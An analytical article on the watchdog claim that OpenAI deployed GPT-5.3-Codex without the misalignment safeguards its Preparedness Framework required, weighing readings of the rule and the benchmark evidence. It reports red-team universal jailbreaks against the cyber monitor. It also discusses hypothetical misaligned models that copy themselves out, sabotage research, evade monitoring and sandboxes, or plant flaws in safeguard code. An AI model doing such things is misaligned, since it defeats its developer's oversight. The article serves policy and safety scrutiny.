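# The Midas Project's claim that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its Preparedness Framework

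## The release of GPT-5.3-Codex and the accusation against OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, an AI model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. Within five days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project publicly alleged that OpenAI had released the model without some of those safeguards. The group said this broke SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which since January 2026 has required large AI developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. OpenAI disputes the allegation. Nolan (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the case might become the first test of the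 law.

### The model and its launch

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps while a person steers or watches. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement, presented the new version as combining the coding skill of GPT-5.2-Codex with the broader reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. By OpenAI's own figures, the model was barely better than its predecessor on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering problems (56.8% against 56.4%). It gained far more on tests of operating a computer. Its score rose from 64.0% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which measures work at the command line, and from 38.2% to 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, where a model uses a desktop by looking at the screen and people score about 72%.

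Before the release, OpenAI's Codex team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. At launch, the model was adjusting the number of processors serving the public as traffic rose and fell. AI companies call such use internal deployment. It matters to this dispute because the central safeguards concern what a model might do inside the company that built it, although the public argument has mostly been about the release.

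At launch, anyone with a paid ChatGPT plan could use GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex app, at the command line, in a code editor or on the web. OpenAI withheld API access, which lets developers build a model into their own software. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that full API access would have let customers automate the model at scale. People who frequently used the riskier security functions had to verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* states that automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable of cyberattacks. OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

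All of these restrictions are misuse safeguards, which are meant to stop people from using the model to cause harm. The Midas Project's complaint is about misalignment safeguards, which a company can lack even if it has many misuse safeguards. Misalignment safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research.

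The reason for the caution was the High rating. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left out that qualification in a post on X the same day. Goldman quoted him as calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework".

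### How the Preparedness Framework works

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, was in force at the launch. It covers only what the company calls severe harm and leaves lesser harms to other policies. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

The Preparedness Framework has three Tracked Categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, an area must create a plausible risk of severe harm that OpenAI can measure and that did not exist with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Each category has two thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while one with Critical capability creates a qualitatively new way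 to cause it. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI has not yet specified any that would be adequate, so for now it must halt further development of a model that reaches this threshold.

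The framework also has Research Categories, areas that OpenAI studies because they could contribute to severe harm but for which it has set no High or Critical threshold. One is long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to realise a High threat such as a cyberattack. The first version of the framework included this under a broader heading, Model Autonomy. In the second version, OpenAI split up that heading, making self-improvement a Tracked Category and long-range autonomy a Research Category, saying that its account of the threat from long-range autonomy was not yet mature enough for closer tracking. OpenAI later defended itself by pointing to the model's lack of long-range autonomy, a capability for which its own policy set no threshold.

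The decision on a particular model goes through several stages:

- Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
- The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders drawn from across the company, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper testing.
- If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, an internal document that lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
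- The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation.
- OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, takes the decision.

The leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair, and can act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework allows for outside testing and expert opinions, mostly when OpenAI thinks them warranted, but no outsider has a vote. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and the reasons for its decision, as well as information about safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold. It publishes these in the system card. Outsiders checking whether OpenAI has kept to the framework therefore rely largely on documents that OpenAI wrote.

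### The Midas Project's claims

The Midas Project, founded by its executive director, Tyler Johnston, describes itself as a watchdog nonprofit (The Midas Project, 2025). In the same press release, it announced a report on the promises sixteen AI companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to adopt policies with "red lines" for dangerous models. The Midas Project found that most of the companies had fallen short in at least some respect, but it listed OpenAI among those whose policies addressed serious risks, including misuse in cybersecurity. The group also runs Watchtower, a dashboard of changes to companies' safety policies and what the group regards as violations of them.

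By 10 February 2026, when Fortune published Nolan's report, the group had turned to GPT-5.3-Codex. Its accusation consists of five claims:

1. The Preparedness Framework required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity.
2. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before it deployed the model.
3. OpenAI cannot escape the requirement by saying that the model lacks long-range autonomy, because it cannot definitively prove this. A previous, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.
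4. If the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.
5. OpenAI therefore violated SB 53, which makes a developer's own safety commitments legally binding.

The claims can succeed or fail separately. If the framework requires misalignment safeguards for any High cybersecurity model that OpenAI deploys widely inside the company, the absence of those safeguards is enough for a breach, however autonomous the model is. If the requirement applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy, their absence is not enough, and the Midas Project relies on the further argument that OpenAI cannot prove the model lacks such autonomy. This is a considerably weaker claim than that the model has it, and it establishes a breach only if a developer that is unsure must act as though the capability were present. OpenAI had taken roughly that approach to the cybersecurity threshold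 itself.

The complaint about timing is that OpenAI failed to clarify the framework before the launch. That failure would not by itself violate the framework, because a company can write a bad rule and still obey it. It does affect how much benefit of the doubt OpenAI deserves, and the dates support the Midas Project. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, placed that model below High in cybersecurity but forecast that capabilities would keep rising fast. In the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, on the immediate predecessor of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". OpenAI also had a procedure for amending the framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and the leadership decides on it, but it did not use that procedure to publish a clearer rule in time. Instead, on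 the day of the launch, it wrote in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would make its meaning more explicit in future versions. On 4 February, the framework still mentioned long-range autonomy in its description of the cybersecurity risk, but not in the line that calls for misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". OpenAI says the framework requires misalignment safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. It also says GPT-5.3-Codex did not show such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgment of its internal experts.

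Johnston told Fortune that the potential violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". In his view, the law requires a company to do little more than choose its own safety plan, be honest about it and change it openly when it no longer suits. Fortune revised its story on the day of publication, changing the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegations and moving the company's statement of compliance higher up. It also added that OpenAI had meant the note in the system card to clarify ambiguous language.

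The Midas Project has since restated part of its case. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the group written no earlier than late March 2026, Gallagher maintains that the High rating should have triggered misalignment safeguards. She classes OpenAI's conduct as evading the rules, and xAI's release of a model that scored worse on an honesty test than xAI's own policy allowed as ignoring them. She describes SB 53 as a law that leaves companies to write their own standards and check their own compliance, but does not explicitly repeat the group's February claim that OpenAI broke it.

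The Midas Project made its accusation publicly, but it is unclear whether it also took the matter to the California Attorney General, whose office would not confirm or deny an investigation when Fortune asked. Neither Nolan nor Gallagher mentions a formal complaint, and none has turned up elsewhere.

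## What OpenAI meant by treating the model as High in cybersecurity

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without concluding that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project's first claim depends on that rating. If a precautionary High rating imposes fewer requirements than a confirmed one, the claim fails however the rule on misalignment safeguards is interpreted.

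### The definition of High

Under the framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI names two ways in which a model could do so, and either is enough:

- It automates whole operations, from start to finish, against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with a fair standard of defence.
- It automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", meaning flaws that an attacker could use in a real operation.

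At the High level, OpenAI is mainly concerned that familiar kinds of attack could become so easy and frequent that they upset the balance between attackers and defenders. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise a new attack strategy given only a stated goal.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published on 10 December 2025, describes High differently from the framework, as the ability either to develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses and industrial sites. The first criterion is stricter than the framework, but the second is looser because helping with an intrusion takes much less capability than automating one. In the same post, OpenAI said it was already planning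 and evaluating as though each new model could reach High.

### OpenAI's three tests

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through to its goal, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid notice. It tests these skills with three benchmarks and sets a pass mark for each, which the framework calls an indicative threshold. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that excelling on all three is "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that passes them all may still not be High. OpenAI did not publish the pass marks, so outsiders cannot tell by how much a model cleared them.

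The first benchmark is a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieves hidden text. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. But in its launch announcement, OpenAI reported a gain on capture-the-flag challenges from 67.4% to 77.6%. The two results probably come from different sets of challenges or different ways of scoring. In December, OpenAI had reported a score of 76% for the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Eight days later, in *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), it called GPT-5.2-Codex its strongest model yet on the professional set, which does not fit with a score of 67.4% on the same scale.

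The second benchmark, CVE-Bench, measures consistency. The model has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing the source code or descriptions of the flaws. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each and counted how often the model succeeded on the first try. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%.

This small difference mattered a lot because OpenAI said in December that it had not rated GPT-5.2-Codex as High because the model lacked consistency. It wrote that a pattern of even occasional mistakes was incompatible with attacks on the scale that High implies. If OpenAI kept the same pass mark in February, that mark was above 87% and no higher than 90%. The difference between those percentages is about three attempts out of 102, which chance alone could produce.

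The third benchmark, Cyber Range, tests whole operations in a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex made its clearest advance here, passing 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), while GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight (53%). Four of the 15 were new, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of them, while GPT-5.2-Codex passed none. The results were closer on the 11 older scenarios, of which GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nine and GPT-5.2-Codex eight. One of GPT-5.2-Codex's eight passes was doubtful because it used a route the scenario's designers did not intend. GPT-5.3-Codex failed that scenario after OpenAI had closed the route.

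Cyber Range has two limits that matter for the definition of High. OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds once in 16 attempts, so the score measures the model's best performance and is weak evidence of its reliability. OpenAI also acknowledges that the simulated networks lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, whereas the first part of the definition concerns reasonably defended targets. Even a perfect score would not have shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate attacks on such targets, and the model still failed the hardest scenarios involving the evasion of defences. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the results, which fits poorly with its later defence.

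### What outside testers found

Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, ran GPT-5.3-Codex on its own challenges, with up to 1,000 turns for each. For comparison, it also reran two earlier models that OpenAI had not treated as High in cybersecurity.

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 68% | 86% |
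| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evasion | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's Codex software and the two older models in Irregular's own software. GPT-5.2-Codex had scored 79% on network attacks in December, when Irregular used a different set-up and only medium and hard challenges, so such results can change a lot for reasons other than the model. Still, there is no evidence in Irregular's figures that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed a capability threshold that its predecessors had not.

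Irregular also tested the model on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage operation under realistic constraints and recover when something goes wrong. Neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex solved any of the challenges. Of the published tests, this one comes closest to the first part of the definition, and it is the best evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was not High on that part.

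The system card provides some evidence for the second part, the automated discovery of useful flaws. According to the card, experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown bugs in open and closed source software, and saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But OpenAI does not report how many bugs they found, how serious the bugs were or how much the experts contributed, all of which would matter for a claim that the model had automated the work.

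On this evidence, "we cannot rule it out" describes the model's abilities fairly, and perhaps slightly generously. Altman went further than the evidence when he said the model "hits" High, and so did OpenAI when it wrote in the launch announcement that it would "classify" the model as High.

### Whether a precautionary High carries the same duties

Section 3.3 of the framework lists three courses for the Safety Advisory Group: finding that a model has crossed the High threshold, finding that it has not, or calling for further testing. The group may find that a model has not crossed the threshold if the automated tests stayed below their pass marks, but GPT-5.3-Codex had reached all of them. OpenAI took neither of the other two courses. It treated the model as High as a precaution, while leaving open whether it was. This was not in itself a breach, since the list begins with "These can include".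 But the framework has no explicit rule on what OpenAI must do after giving a precautionary rating.

The Preparedness Framework can be read literally as requiring little of OpenAI here. The duty to have adequate safeguards before deployment applies to systems that "reach High capability", and OpenAI never found that GPT-5.3-Codex had done so. If a system only "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards but not to finish it. On this reading, every safeguard that accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex was voluntary, and OpenAI was free to leave some out.

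I do not think this argument works, mostly because of OpenAI's own texts. The promise to start work early covers the period before OpenAI has decided how to rate a model, and does not permit it to release a model without deciding. OpenAI also states in the framework that it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and that it takes this uncertainty into account. It says that its three benchmarks cannot prove that a model is High. If the duties applied only once a model was proven to be High, a developer could avoid them by not looking for proof.

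OpenAI's conduct supports the same reading. In the system card, it described the launch as "activating the associated safeguards", without excepting any. It also used the word "treating" for the model's High rating in biology, where it applied all the safeguards it uses for other High models. It wrote a Safeguards Report on cybersecurity, and the Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards sufficient, which is the procedure the framework prescribes for a model that has crossed a threshold. On its *Cyber Safety* page, OpenAI told developers that the High treatment under the framework "requires additional safeguards".

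OpenAI has not defended itself by arguing that the rating was provisional, either. Its statement to Nolan was about long-range autonomy. So a High rating given as a precaution seems to carry the same duties as a confirmed one, and OpenAI has acted as if it does. This leaves open which safeguards are "associated" with the rating, which is what the Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about.

OpenAI has since used the same "cannot rule out" wording for the next level, Critical, with mixed implications for this argument. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. The precaution had immediate consequences inside the company, which paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every agentic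 use of the model for misalignment. But OpenAI announced only a partial pause, not the halt to development that version 2 of the framework prescribes for a Critical model. Unless it regarded the new controls as the safeguards that the framework still lacked, it gave "cannot rule out" less force than a finding of Critical.

### How OpenAI met the first two requirements

For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the framework has three items that begin with the word "require":

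1. security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard;
2. misuse safeguards that meet the High standard, for external deployment;
3. misalignment safeguards that meet the High standard, for large-scale internal deployment.

The Midas Project's accusation concerns the third item. OpenAI devoted most of the safeguards section of its system card to the second.

Security controls protect the model itself, above all its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without OpenAI's restrictions. The framework's High standard includes strict limits on which employees have access, several layers of defence, security staff on call around the clock and regular audits by outsiders. In the system card, OpenAI only briefly describes how it met this standard, mentioning access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on data leaving its systems, monitoring,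 and teams that look for intruders and disloyal insiders. OpenAI seems to have reused this passage from an earlier card, because it refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product from July 2025. The controls may well be adequate, but OpenAI reports no audit results, so outsiders have to rely on its own account.

OpenAI published far more about its misuse safeguards. It sorts cybersecurity requests into three classes: low-risk dual-use work, high-risk dual-use work, and harmful actions such as stealing credentials or deploying malware on someone else's systems. Dual-use work is work that could help either attackers or defenders. Four layers of safeguards use these classes.

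OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk requests, to hold back the risky details on high-risk ones and to refuse harmful actions. The model followed this policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex did, but slightly less often than GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI said it was more helpful than GPT-5.2 Thinking on legitimate security work.

OpenAI's monitor has two tiers. A fast classifier picks out traffic that concerns cybersecurity, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such material. A slower reasoning model then decides which class the material belongs to. On a test set of deliberately hard cases, this second model caught 77.8% of the user prompts and 88.8% of the responses it should have caught. It also raised many false alarms, as only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses it flagged belonged in the high-risk or harmful classes. OpenAI accepted this to miss fewer dangerous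 exchanges, but it listed the volume of false alarms among the remaining risks because they can delay the detection of a real attacker.

OpenAI tracks the risk from each account over time. Depending on the case, it may warn the user, restrict access to the advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. People review some of the high-risk cases.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the company's identity-check scheme as a way to spare defenders the friction of its other safeguards, since a request to find flaws in code can come from the owner or an intruder. Members still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. A business can apply for a whole team.

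OpenAI extended this approach to GPT-5.4 Thinking in March. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), it was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, which built on those for GPT-5.3-Codex. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to open Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and to provide a more permissive model for defensive work.

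Before the February launch, OpenAI hired testers to attack the monitor, using earlier models in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. They spent 3,526 hours across two campaigns. In the first, they looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning inputs that reliably defeat the safeguards across a range of forbidden requests, and found six complete and 14 partial ones. In the second, they looked for individual failures and confirmed 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately tested GPT-5.3-Codex with the monitor switched on. In about ten hours, the institute developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

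OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed further hardening but that the safeguards as a whole sufficiently minimised the risk. It argued that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, that people who use them still face detection and enforcement, and that it can fix weaknesses quickly once they are found. The first argument looks weak because the UK institute found a universal jailbreak in ten hours, although few attackers are as skilled. The second is stronger, but much of the enforcement begins with a flag from the same monitor, so the safeguards are less independent than their number suggests.

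The jailbreaks and missed cases do not breach the second requirement. The framework does not specify how often a safeguard may fail. It leaves the Safety Advisory Group to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the group found that they were. The Midas Project has not based its accusation on these failures.

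## Whether the framework required safeguards against misalignment

The Midas Project's reading of the Preparedness Framework fits the text better than OpenAI's, although OpenAI's is possible. The Midas Project holds that High cybersecurity capability alone requires misalignment safeguards once OpenAI uses a model on a large scale internally (the unconditional reading). OpenAI holds that the framework requires them only if the model also has long-range autonomy (the conditional reading). The readings differ less in practice than they appear to in the public argument, because proof that a model lacks such autonomy would largely satisfy both. They differ most when nobody has measured the model's autonomy well.

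### The wording of the rule

OpenAI sets out the rule in a table of its Tracked Categories, with a row for each capability at each threshold. The two columns after the threshold are headed "Associated risk of severe harm" and "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines".

The risk column for High cybersecurity describes two dangers. One is that attackers could automate and multiply familiar kinds of cyberattack. The other comes from the model itself. OpenAI writes that, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to get past the technical limits on their activity could damage the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. Its examples of such limits are monitoring and sandboxes (closed-off computing environments that restrict what a program can reach).

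The safeguard column lists the three requirements for security controls, misuse safeguards and misalignment safeguards, along with a promise to contribute to better cyberdefence. The misalignment item refers to Appendix C.2, on safeguards against a misaligned model, and ends with "for large-scale internal deployment". Autonomy does not appear in this column. The dispute is therefore about whether a condition in OpenAI's description of a risk also limits the requirement beside it.

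At the High level, the table lists safeguards against misalignment only for cybersecurity. It requires security controls and misuse safeguards for a model that is High in biology, and only security controls for one that is High in self-improvement.

Large-scale internal use triggers the misalignment item, while public release triggers the misuse item. Selling GPT-5.3-Codex without using it internally would not have triggered the misalignment item. If OpenAI broke this rule, the breach began when internal use became large-scale, which may have been before the launch on 5 February. Withdrawing the model from customers would not have ended the breach.

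OpenAI does not define "large-scale" in the framework, and it might have argued that its internal use was too small to count. It did not make that argument in the system card or in its statement to Nolan. The system card describes a "large-scale monitoring system" that covers all internal use of Codex through the company's standard software. This suggests that staff used Codex widely, though OpenAI gives no figures for GPT-5.3-Codex in particular.

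### OpenAI's note on the wording

In a note at the end of the system card's discussion of internal deployment, OpenAI wrote that the framework's existing wording "is ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that any internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model requires safeguards, however little autonomy the model has. OpenAI said the "intended meaning" was that it needs safeguards when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

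The framework had already linked misalignment to autonomy before this launch, using the words "in conjunction with" to describe a risk. OpenAI's note uses the same words to limit a requirement, which makes the note an interpretation of the rule. The note is fairly weak evidence of what OpenAI meant in April 2025, because the company published it on the day the narrower meaning became useful and cited no draft or earlier statement in support.

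OpenAI also described the risk more loosely a few paragraphs before the note. It wrote that internal deployment becomes a concern in its own right as models reach High cybersecurity capability, because that capability can remove a key bottleneck to harm inside the company. Its example was a model inclined to copy itself out of OpenAI's systems or sabotage research, which could plausibly succeed if it had further capabilities "such as long range autonomy". OpenAI gave autonomy here as one example of what could make a misaligned model dangerous, but in the note it counted only autonomy.

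According to Nolan, OpenAI says both that the wording is ambiguous and that the Midas Project's interpretation is wrong. Both can be true if OpenAI's intention determines the meaning. If readers have only the published text to go on, they can't call either interpretation of an ambiguous rule simply wrong. Whether the note could change OpenAI's obligations is a separate question that depends on SB 53.

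The choice of reading matters greatly because OpenAI conceded in the same part of the card that its internal monitoring would be inadequate for a Safeguards Report on these risks.

### The case for the conditional reading

OpenAI states its reading in the system card without arguing for it. The following argument is a reconstruction from the text of the framework:

1. Each safeguard in the table answers a risk in the same row.
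2. Misalignment safeguards answer the risk that a model escapes OpenAI's control, and OpenAI describes that risk only in conjunction with long-range autonomy.
3. OpenAI does not need a safeguard against a risk that the model does not pose.
4. So a model that is High in cybersecurity but lacks long-range autonomy does not need misalignment safeguards.

There is good support for the premise that safeguards are meant to address particular risks. The column heading includes the term "risk-specific", and the two dangers in the cybersecurity row correspond closely to the misuse and misalignment items. In section 4.1, OpenAI says it selects safeguards by identifying the plausible ways the associated risk could come about in the proposed deployment, finding safeguards that address each of them, and deciding how to measure whether those safeguards work. Section 4.2 sets a general requirement for safeguards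 that sufficiently minimise the "associated risk", the term also used in the heading of the risk column.

But OpenAI also ties safeguards to thresholds. It describes the table as a breakdown of thresholds, risks and "safeguards for those thresholds", and opens section 4.1 by stating that each threshold has its own class of guidelines. A safeguard can exist because of a particular risk and still be compulsory whenever a model crosses the threshold. A fire code might require sprinklers in every tall building because fires in crowded towers are deadly, and the owner of a half-empty tower would still have to install them.

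The premise about autonomy accurately describes the risk column. The opening of Appendix C.2 also gives it some support, because OpenAI writes there that several capabilities pose risks when models can "autonomously execute a severe harm". A model that cannot do this would seem to fall outside the appendix.

Long-range autonomy seems a poor test of whether a model needs misalignment safeguards, because a misaligned model might do serious damage without it. OpenAI lists "undermining safeguards" as a separate Research Category, and one of its examples is a model that sabotages safeguards over time by planting vulnerabilities in their code. A coding model could do that over many short tasks, each assigned by a person. OpenAI could answer that it deals with this danger elsewhere, by requiring the safeguards case for a High model to hold up against any tendency to undermine safeguards that OpenAI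 discovers. That is a fair account of how the framework is organized, but it doesn't show that autonomy is a good test.

OpenAI could also point to the framework's second table, which covers the Research Categories. In the row for long-range autonomy, the "Potential response" column contains a rule that if a model has High or Critical capability in any Tracked Category, OpenAI will require a "misalignment" safeguards report. The rule does not mention autonomy, so on its own it would require a misalignment report for every High model. The natural interpretation is that it applies only to High models that also have long-range autonomy, since that is the subject of the row. So OpenAI sometimes leaves readers to infer a condition from a neighbouring column. This is probably the best textual argument for the conditional reading, but it is an inference from the two tables and does not appear in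 the system card or in OpenAI's statement to Nolan.

The comparison holds only in part. A reader of the second table has to supply the subject of the row, as readers of tables ordinarily do. The subject of the disputed row is High cybersecurity capability. A reader who adds autonomy to the safeguard column has to take it from one half of an explanation in the previous column.

The weakest premise is that OpenAI needs no safeguard where it sees no risk. The selection process in section 4.1 gives this some support, since an implausible route to harm needs no safeguard. But OpenAI is supposed to set out the plausible routes in a Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group then assesses. OpenAI has to establish the absence of a risk through that process, so it cannot cite that absence as a reason to skip the process.

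The framework's treatment of misuse supports the same reading, though this too is an inference from the text. Appendix C.1, on malicious users, lists several claims that could show that OpenAI's misuse safeguards are sufficient. One is that the people with access will not use the model in a way that creates a risk of severe harm. If that is true, there is no misuse risk left to guard against, yet OpenAI presents it as a way of meeting the misuse requirement. By analogy, a model's lack of autonomy would be a way of meeting the misalignment requirement.

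On the unconditional reading, autonomy makes no difference to the requirement, so a defender of OpenAI might ask why the row mentions it. An adequate answer is that the phrase explains why OpenAI was worried enough to include the item. The word "guidelines" in the column heading could also suggest that nothing in the column is strictly binding. OpenAI has not made that argument in its published defence, and it would be hard to reconcile with the word "Require" at the start of the item.

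### The case for the unconditional reading

The opposing argument is simpler:

1. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity.
2. For such a model, the framework requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.
3. The requirement contains no further condition, and a phrase in the description of a risk does not add one.
4. So OpenAI needed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, however autonomous the model was.

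Almost all the disagreement is about the third premise. OpenAI's critics publicly cite the plain wording of the rule. The arguments from other parts of the framework are inferences from its text, and Nolan does not report either side making them.

The plain wording is strong evidence because OpenAI wrote other conditions into the safeguard column. It limited the misuse item to external deployment and the misalignment item to large-scale internal deployment. It could easily have added that the model must also have long-range autonomy.

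OpenAI did not mention long-range autonomy in this column or in the column for the capabilities that bring a row into effect. The second omission weakens OpenAI's best reply, which is that the conditions in this column all concern the kind of deployment and the other columns describe capabilities, so autonomy might be missing here because of the table's layout.

Another argument for the unconditional reading is that it gives the cybersecurity item a clear purpose, which is to extend protection to cyber-capable models whose autonomy OpenAI has not established. The table of Research Categories already calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model combines long-range autonomy with any High capability. If the cybersecurity item covers only those models, as the conditional reading holds, it seems to add little.

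This argument loses much of its force because the framework treats the two categories differently. The Research Categories table lists a Safeguards Report only as a potential response, while the cybersecurity row requires safeguards that meet the High standard. OpenAI also wrote that it would set deployment milestones for long-range autonomy as the category matured. On the conditional reading, the cybersecurity item could therefore require safeguards for the models best equipped to escape control, where the table lists only a possible report. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a Safeguards Report has to describe actual safeguards and how well they work.

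The most persuasive evidence is in Appendix C.2, where OpenAI explains how it could show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. It has to establish that one or more of five claims adequately covers every plausible known route to severe harm. Four of the claims concern the model's values, its obedience to instructions, the oversight of its actions and the design of the system around it. The other claim is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". OpenAI listed the safeguards for this claim as "Not applicable", since it depends on testing. It named long-range autonomy evaluations showing that the model "cannot act autonomously" as possible evidence.

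OpenAI therefore treated proving that a model lacked long-range autonomy as a way to satisfy the misalignment requirement. If the requirement never applied to models without long-range autonomy, there would be little reason to include this option, because every model that could qualify for it would already be exempt.

OpenAI could reply that the appendix is explicitly illustrative and covers all the Tracked Categories. It could add that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that a model might be able to carry out one kind of attack alone but not another. The claim would then rule out some routes to harm, and other safeguards would address the rest. These replies give the claim some purpose on the conditional reading, but they do not explain why the suggested evidence refers to the same capability that OpenAI says must be present before the requirement applies.

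The appendix also makes the unconditional reading less severe than it first appears. A model that cannot act alone would not need elaborate protections against its own scheming. OpenAI would instead have to test the model's autonomy, put the results in a Safeguards Report and persuade the Safety Advisory Group that they were enough. The readings therefore differ mainly over the burden of proof. The unconditional reading requires safeguards unless OpenAI can show that autonomy is absent, whereas the conditional reading requires them under this item only if autonomy is present.

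The conditional reading is harder to accept because OpenAI had not committed to measuring autonomy before each release. For Research Categories such as autonomy, it promised only to work towards rigorous evaluations and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. Its promise to publish capability evaluations for major deployments covers only the Tracked Categories. On the conditional reading, a firm requirement would therefore depend on a capability with no set threshold and no guaranteed test, and outsiders might never learn whether the requirement applied. OpenAI may still have intended such a rule, perhaps because it thought its understanding of autonomy was too immature to support anything firmer. But when a rule has two possible meanings, it is reasonable to prefer the one that lets people tell when the rule applies.

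The framework's definitions of long-range autonomy and High cybersecurity capability also overlap. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a High threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and one of the two ways to be High in cybersecurity is to automate whole operations. A model that can do this comes close to having long-range autonomy by definition, though not entirely, because autonomy also includes deceiving people where an attack requires it, and a person might direct an automated attack at important moments. The conditional reading therefore makes a clear difference only for models that are High in the other way, by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out either capability for GPT-5.3-Codex, which is hard to reconcile with a defence based on the model's lack of autonomy.

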